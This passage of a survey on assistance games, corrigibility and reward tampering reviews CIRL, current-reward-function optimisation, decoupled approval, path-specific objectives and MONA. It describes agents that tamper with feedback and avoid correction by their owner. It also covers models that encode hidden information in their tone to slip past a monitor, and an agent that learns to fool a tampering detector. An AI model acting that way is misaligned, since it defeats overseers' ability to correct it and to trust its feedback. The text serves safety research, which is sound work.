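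A literal robot assumes that she acts as if she were alone. If she wants the low shape, she has to place her block at the side. If she wants the tall one, she can start with either position, so the robot expects her to choose the side half the time. When it sees a block at the side, its belief in the low shape rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The robot still assigns a higher probability to the tall shape and puts its own block on top. If she had placed hers on top, the robot would have put its block at the side and again finished the tall shape. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the low shape is below one-third, she can't get that shape whatever she does, however rational the robot assumes she is.

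A pragmatic robot expects her to consider how a literal robot would react. If she wanted the tall shape, she would put her block on top, because a literal robot would then be certain of her goal. A block at the side therefore means she wants the low shape. She loses nothing by signalling this way, since both orders are equally good for building the tall shape. Lazarski and Fisac call a game action-separable if this reasoning gives every goal its own signals and no signal reduces the value the players can achieve. They prove that in such games one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result, as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and actions.

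Here, a robot is "corrigible" if the human can achieve any of the goals, whatever the robot initially believes. This is narrower than respecting an off switch, and it doesn't help if her goal is not on the robot's list. The result does show that a robot can be impossible to correct even when it has the right objective and considers the right goal possible, because it interprets her actions too literally.

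They argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate, but more control does not always mean better results. If the robot's initial belief of 20 per cent is accurate, the chances of getting the right shape are as follows.

| How the human chooses | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As if she were alone | 80% | 60% |
| To signal what she wants | 80% | 100% |

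If someone wants the tall shape but happens to start at the side, the pragmatic robot will give them the low one. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method only in simulation, so it is unclear how many people would signal in the way the method assumes.

### Language-model assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to train a chatbot in an assistance game. The players' actions are messages, and θ is a written description of a task. One language model plays a user who has this task, and another judges at the end whether the assistant completed it. They argue that the assistant would learn to ask questions and would have less incentive to deceive, because the judge has the task description and fooling the simulated user would not change its verdict. For programming tasks, hidden tests could replace the judge.

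Researchers have since built systems that resemble parts of this plan. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines a conversational assistance game in which the user's intent is hidden and her effort in reading and answering questions reduces the reward. A language model plays the user. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), an assistant chooses between asking a question, answering, and giving several answers for different interpretations. The simulated user then returns a final answer, which the training program compares with a stored correct answer. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) rewards performance on a task whose details only the user knows, and subtracts a penalty for long conversations.

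Training an assistant over several turns with a simulated user is not enough to create an assistance game. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the objective is again the rating, and the assistant learns to maximise its average across the conversation. The ratings were useful, since the trained assistants satisfied more items on independent checklists than the original model did.

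Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, argue that reinforcement learning on an inferred reward often encourages agents to finish tasks alone when they should leave important decisions to people. They instead trained a coding assistant to increase the user's empowerment, or her ability to bring about the changes she wants. In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78 per cent of the time, and it made 38 per cent fewer suggestions.

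In principle, θ can include a person's wish to make their own decisions, and a CIRL robot would then respect it. The criticism applies when designers leave this wish out of the reward. In the Minecraft game, the reward counts only blocks, so an assistant that built a whole house correctly would receive the full reward even if its partner wanted to design the roof herself.

### From the game to the training procedure

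A CIRL robot never observes its reward, but the algorithm that trains it needs one. In the Minecraft game, the training program had access to each blueprint and computed the rewards from it. The assistant chose its actions using only what it could observe, as CIRL requires, while the algorithm used the true rewards and blueprints to adjust the assistant's network. This part of training is ordinary reinforcement learning and depends on the secure feedback assumption, which is reasonable in a simulated game.

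It is less reasonable for a chatbot whose judge reads its messages. Suppose the assistant completes 70 per cent of its tasks and the judge accepts half of all false claims of success. If the assistant honestly reports its failures, its average reward is 0.7. If it always claims success, its average is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Because the judge knows the task, the assistant no longer gains reward by fooling the simulated user, but it can still do so by fooling the judge. Hidden tests have a similar weakness if the assistant's code can interfere with the program that runs them, as some coding models that Anthropic and METR studied learned to do.

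The incentive argument also depends on the policy playing the game well. The PPO assistant trained on the shared reward had the right objective and still did almost nothing. Turner's point about reward also applies here, because training on the true reward strengthens whatever behaviour earned it in simulation, which may not include treating human feedback as evidence in every situation. The simulated builders could not be flattered or worn down by repeated questions, so the assistant could not learn what such influence would do. We can therefore infer little from its good behaviour in Minecraft about how a similar assistant would treat a person it could talk to.

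After deployment, nobody can compute the true reward, because no program has access to the user's θ. The assistant can still update its beliefs about θ from her actions. But if the company retrains it on her ratings, the ratings become the objective again, regardless of the game the assistant was originally trained to play.

### What the experiments measured

| Work | Main measurements |
| --- | --- |
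| Malik and colleagues | Computing time, and how often the players made the right meal |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Progress on the house, the human's actions, and ratings of helpfulness |
| Lazarski and Fisac | What the robot believes about the goal after one human action |
| Ellis and colleagues | Users' preferences, accepted suggestions, and number of suggestions |

These measures cover helpfulness, speed or goal inference, not manipulation or tampering. An assistant could even raise its helpfulness rating by misleading the person who rates it. Other experiments did measure influence on feedback, including Armstrong and colleagues' grid world, where a child chooses which parent to ask, and Emmons and colleagues' simulation of an assistant that hides products. Both are far simpler than Minecraft. Williams and colleagues measured manipulation by language models, but they trained those models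 on simulated users' ratings and did not compare them with an assistance-game version.

Their booking task would suit such a comparison. Researchers could train one chatbot on the simulated user's ratings and another on whether the trip she wanted was booked, then count how often each reports a failed booking as a success. The second reward would have to come from booking records that the chatbot cannot change. Researchers could also train a third chatbot on this second reward, but without any uncertainty about which trip she wants, to test the incentive argument rather than the effect of a better reward.

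## Other ways to remove the incentive

The argument that a CIRL robot has no incentive to manipulate feedback depends on feedback affecting the robot's payoff only through the robot's own decisions. Designers can create the same causal structure without making the human's hidden reward function the goal. They can keep a programmed reward function or a person's approval as the goal and change which consequences the agent counts when it chooses an action.

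### Judging the future by today's reward function

Let Θₜ be the reward function implemented at time t, and Sₜ the state of the world. A standard agent maximises the expected value of

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

so it can gain by changing Θₜ. In current-reward-function optimisation, an idea that *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* traces to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on self-modifying programs, the agent at time k instead maximises

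Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

The agent predicts the states that each plan would lead to and scores all of them with its current reward function, Θₖ. It can't influence Θₖ, which is already in place when it acts.

In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the initial function rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. Suppose the grid has one of each. If the agent switches the diamond parameter and brings both objects to the goal area, it will receive 2 per step, but that arrangement scores 0 under its present function. Bringing only the rock scores 1, so the agent has no reason to change the parameter.

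When the agent visits the user, she corrects its reward function, and it may then start removing the rocks it collected earlier. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* calls such reversals time-inconsistency (TI) and describes two kinds of agent that handle them differently.

A TI-considering agent takes into account that its later self will follow the later reward function. It predicts that after visiting the user it would bring in the diamond, to which its current reward function assigns −1, so it avoids her and collects rocks.

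A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will always pursue its current reward function. It expects to collect rocks whether or not it visits the user, so it has no reason to avoid her. The shortest route to the rocks crosses her tile, where she corrects the function, and the agent then plans with the corrected version and collects diamonds. But it has no reason to seek her out either, so if she stood in a far corner, it would collect rocks.

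These conclusions require some assumptions:

- The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read it to decide whether to cooperate, the agent might gain by changing it.
- The reward for a given time depends only on the state at that time, and not on which reward function is then in force.
- For the TI-considering agent, the reward function must also carry no information about how the world will change. Otherwise the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.

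A TI-considering agent protects its reward function from accidental changes, but also from changes by its owner. Among standard algorithms, SARSA, which values an action by what the agent actually does next, may produce TI-considering agents, while Q-learning, which assumes the best next action, may produce TI-ignoring ones.

### What people would have asked for

An agent with a counterfactual reward function pursues the goal that people would have given it if it had behaved differently. Its designers choose a safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there, that should influence people very little. The agent then maximises

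Σ R(Sₜ; Θ′ₜ),

where the states Sₜ are the real ones and Θ′ₜ is the reward function people would have installed if the agent had followed the safe policy. Nothing the agent really does can change Θ′ₜ, so the learning process is uninfluenceable, as in CIRL.

The robot in the product example can ask a customer plainly whether she wants A or B, or press her until she says A. If the safe policy is to ask plainly, the robot now earns 1 for a working product of the kind she would have named when asked plainly. Asking plainly and making what she names is worth 0.8, as it was for the robot that maximises ratings. Pressing her and making A is worth 0.5, because she would have named A only half the time.

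This robot takes her answer as its goal, even in the 10 per cent of cases where it is wrong. A CIRL robot treats the answer as evidence and can allow for her mistakes, but only if its designers have told it how she makes them. The counterfactual design doesn't need that model of her mistakes. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, the agent can learn from experience how people update reward functions, provided the same causes operate in the real and the imagined case. The design also needs the assumptions listed above for the TI-considering agent, and even then the agent may have an incentive to seek more information about what people would have asked for.

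The drawback is that some corrections would never have happened under the safe policy. Suppose a garden robot drives over the tulips and its owner adds a rule against it. If the robot had followed the safe policy and stood still, she would never have thought of the rule, so the robot may disregard it.

### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

The designs above protect the reward function but not its input. A robot vacuum cleaner that scores its plans with today's function will still cover its dirt sensor if that function rewards a clean reading. Belief-based rewards, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, replace the reading with the agent's own belief about the world. The agent maximises

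Σ R(Bₜ; Θ),

where Bₜ is its belief state, a summary of what it has learned so far. Suppose the reward is the probability that the robot gives to the floor being clean. If it covers the sensor in a room it knows is dirty, the reading changes but its belief doesn't, so it gains nothing.

The agent could instead interfere with the program that forms its beliefs. One version of the program might record 90 per cent confidence in a clean floor as (0.9, 0.1), and the next version might record it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses the first number would then reward the wrong thing. A TI-considering agent may therefore resist changes to this program, including improvements. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence it if the reward function is fixed and the program affects the world only through the agent's actions.

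The reward function also has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can get unwarranted reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. And the beliefs have to include the facts that matter to the task. Training a program only to predict future readings encourages it to represent hidden dirt only if a later reading might reveal that dirt, for instance because someone may uncover the sensor.

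*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* works out what each agent would do in the grid if it planned perfectly. The belief-based agent is meant for the other version of the grid, where the agent can fake its observations.

| Agent | Does it tamper? | Does it accept correction? | What it collects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Yes, it switches a parameter | No, it avoids the user | Rocks and diamonds |
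| Current reward function, TI-considering | Only by avoiding the user | No | Rocks |
| Current reward function, TI-ignoring | No | Yes, when it crosses her tile | Diamonds |
| Counterfactual reward function | No | Yes, it predicts the correction | Diamonds |
| Direct learner (CIRL) | No | Yes, it goes to her as soon as possible | Diamonds |
| Belief-based, in the grid with fake observations | No, with a suitable reward function | That grid has no user | Diamonds |

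The TI-considering agent's detour counts as tampering because the designers assumed the agent would not walk around the user. The counterfactual agent succeeds only if it has already learned how the user updates the function, and the direct learner succeeds only if it knows she is trustworthy.

### Judging one action and taking another

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) replace rewards with approval, a number that expresses how good a person thinks an action is, including its long-term consequences. Because the person has already considered the future, the agent only needs to pick the action with the highest approval. It therefore has no reason to prepare for later tampering, but it may still tamper whenever a single action would immediately raise its approval.

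Decoupled approval removes this gain as well. At each step, training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out.
2. It separately draws a second action, the query, from the same policy.
3. The person judges the query, and the judgement reaches the agent through a channel that the action may have disturbed.
4. Training makes the query more or less likely, depending on the judgement that arrives.

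Suppose the policy picks honest work and tampering equally often. The person scores honest work 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score.

| Action judged | Judgement received if the agent also took this action | Average judgement received if it drew its action separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 |
| Tampering | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

Ordinary training favours tampering by 9 points. With separate draws, the disturbance adds 5 points to both averages, so work still leads by its true margin of 1 point.

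The proof assumes that a disturbance adds the same amount to every judgement, whichever action the person is judging. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings. An action breaks the assumption if it raises mainly its own rating. For example, a message might persuade the rater that such messages are helpful. If tampering in the example added 10 only to judgements of tampering, tampering would average 5 and work only 1, so training would again favour tampering. But if the policy tampered only 5 per cent of the time, tampering would average 0.5 and work would still have the higher average. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can still work while such actions are rare, but leave the proof to later work.

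They tested the method in REALab, the simulation platform that Kumar and colleagues describe, where feedback reaches the agent through physical objects. The distance between two blocks encodes each number, so the agent can falsify a number by pushing a block. The task was to collect small apples worth 1 each, then stand on a sensor that unlocked a door to an apple worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

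| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, delivered securely | 6% | 14.8 |

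The agent in the last row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent probably measures accidents. Most of the improvement came from approval without planning ahead. Agents that learned this way collected apples until they came across a block, then threw it and went back to collecting apples. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

These were early experiments on small simulated tasks, and they assumed a nearly ideal judge. A neural network trained on the true rewards supplied the approval judgements over roughly 100 million steps. People would find this harder, partly because they would have to imagine the results of actions that the agent did not take.

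### Leaving one route out of the calculation

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise several of these designs. They call a part of the world, such as a user's political beliefs, "delicate" if designers can't easily say what they want it to be like and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Designers can train the agent to disregard whatever it would gain by changing the user's beliefs, rather than reward it for giving her the right ones.

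Let Z be the delicate part, a the action being considered and ā a default action. The path-specific objective is the return that would follow if a affected everything except Z as it normally does, while Z developed as it would have after ā. This cuts every path from the action through Z to the return.

In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push him into the river. A standard agent pushes him in and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as if he would stay where he is whatever it does, so pushing him has no calculated benefit and the agent takes the long path. If he falls in by accident, it takes the short path. It doesn't try to keep him on the path, but it never moves him in order to reach the ice cream.

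The earlier designs differ mainly in the default they use. Current-reward-function optimisation keeps the reward function as it is now, a counterfactual reward function develops as it would under the safe policy, and decoupled approval uses another sample from the agent's policy.

Farquhar and colleagues also reused the simulated news recommender in which Krueger and colleagues had tried to hide the incentive by moving learners between environments. They scored each recommender as if its choices had not affected the users' interests, and used these scores to choose which ones to copy. The users' interests then changed more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But the interests still changed, and they changed somewhat even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw.

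A path-specific objective therefore makes the agent safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that influence without a motive rarely does harm. Farquhar and colleagues point out that earlier methods of this kind tacitly depend on the same condition. One harmful example is enough to show that a system is unstable, but there is no comparable way to prove that it is stable. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. On this account, the retrained recommender doesn't intend to change anyone's interests, though it may still change them.

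### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a similar idea to language models. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent in state s picks the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Rewards from later steps do not count. Short horizons usually make an agent bad at long tasks, and the approval is there to compensate.

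The agent can earn 0.7 per step by honest work or spend three unrewarded steps taking control of its reward. Under MONA, it has no reason to take the first of those three steps unless the overseer's approval for that step exceeds her approval for honest work by more than 0.7. An overseer who sees no point in the step won't give it that much extra approval, even if she doesn't know that it leads to tampering.

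Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, giving both methods the same rewards.

- In a programming task, a language model first wrote tests for a problem and then a program that had to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. Ordinary training led to trivial tests and poor programs with high scores. The model trained with MONA had lower scores, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.
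- In a loan task, a model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the new text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the information in its tone: it described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. With MONA, changing the stated nationality made no difference to the decisions.
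- In a grid world, an agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw the box go in. Agents with long horizons used one box to block the camera and then scored twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

The method depends on the overseer judging an action by what she expects to happen rather than by what does happen. One variant of the loan task had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval. The model soon learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summary.

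MONA also doesn't prevent misbehaviour that takes a single step. The programming model could still write code that looks up the expected answers, and a chatbot could still flatter its rater or mislead her about the answer she is rating. Much of the manipulation researchers have observed is like this. Designers can make the steps smaller so that an overseer can judge each one accurately, but a very capable agent may do serious harm in a very small step.

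An agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. Training on those experts' approval would have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this loss disappears if the approval correctly reflects the value of the best possible play. If it reflects the value of continuing as an expert would, the agent does at least as well as that expert. In 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and presented it as preparation for more capable ones.

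### How these designs compare with CIRL

| Design | What people must specify | Does it plan for future correction? | May it ignore correction? | Computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIRL | Prior beliefs about θ and a human model | Yes | Yes, if it considers the correction uninformative | High |
| Current reward function, TI-considering | An initial reward function | Yes, to prevent it | It follows a new function but tries not to receive one | Moderate, as it must predict its later selves |
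| Current reward function, TI-ignoring | An initial reward function | No | No | Lower |
| Counterfactual reward function | A safe policy | Yes | Yes, if the safe policy would not have led to it | High |
| Decoupled approval | Approval of single actions | No | No, training uses every judgement | Close to ordinary training |
| Path-specific objective | The delicate part and a default | Depends on the default | Depends on the default | Under 15% extra training time in the recommender simulation |
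| MONA | Approval and the size of a step | Only as far as the overseer does | No, training uses every judgement | Close to ordinary training |

The table omits belief-based rewards because they protect the reward function's input and can be combined with any design that protects the function itself.

All of these designs need human judgement about what matters, but at different points. CIRL needs a theory of how people's behaviour reflects their wishes, which the robot can't learn from behaviour alone. The approval methods need someone who can foresee where an action will lead. Such a person is easier to find for a booking assistant than for a system whose plans its overseers don't understand. Path-specific objectives need a list of delicate things, and the agent can still exploit anything missing from it. They also need a simulator or further assumptions, because designers usually can't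 measure by experiment what would have happened along some paths and not others.

CIRL's advantage is clearest when a correction is likely to come late. A robot that expects to learn more about its owner's wishes has reason to leave her old wardrobe intact. A TI-ignoring robot whose present function favours firewood will chop it up today, even if it could predict that she will change the function tomorrow. Ignoring future changes also makes this robot easier to correct, because it never considers whether her new instruction is a mistake.

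*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* suggests combining the two. The agent would learn the reward function as a CIRL robot does, but its planning would ignore any possible change to the learning process. If the learning went wrong, people could replace the process with one that always returns a fixed reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist. Of these designs, this seems the most promising reply to the problem of fully updated deference, though it works only if the agent's planning actually ignores such changes.

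### Securing the channel instead

Designers can also protect the feedback channel without changing the agent's objective, for example by isolating or encrypting the reward process. Removing opportunities to tamper worked well in the two-product example and in Thaman's tests. Protection also works against agents that tamper by accident or out of habit, whereas a better objective may not.

A sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences, so *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* says isolation and encryption are unlikely to keep working indefinitely as agents improve. But if an agent has no incentive to tamper, making it more capable does not increase the danger of tampering.

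An experiment by Uesato and colleagues illustrates the problem. They trained a neural network to detect tampering in REALab, and it detected every case of tampering by a standard agent it had not been trained on. They then used the detector to penalise a new agent during training and to end the episode when the detector gave a high probability of tampering. The agent eventually learned to move each block a little at a time. It tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, and in 46 per cent it tampered without the detector ending the episode.

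In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because both select for whatever survives them. They imagine an agent that learns it can make money by sending malicious emails. A scanner would probably catch these at first, but if the scanner's output were part of the reward, the agent might learn to compress the emails' code until the scanner no longer recognised it.

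This evidence concerns detectors that the agent trains against, and it applies less to a reward process on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining detectors with methods that remove the incentive, and note that developers can use a detector to decide whether to release a system rather than to train one. The agent then gets no practice at evading the detector, unless developers keep retraining until a system passes.

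The argument that incentives scale better assumes that the diagram shows every route to the feedback and that the trained network maximises the diagram's objective. A protected channel limits the damage if either assumption is false.

Protection is weakest where the feedback comes from people. Engineers can move reward code to another computer, but they can't isolate a rater in the same way. They can have someone else judge the conversation afterwards, so that the assistant can't pressure the rater or question her repeatedly. But she still has to read what the assistant wrote, and that could influence her judgment.
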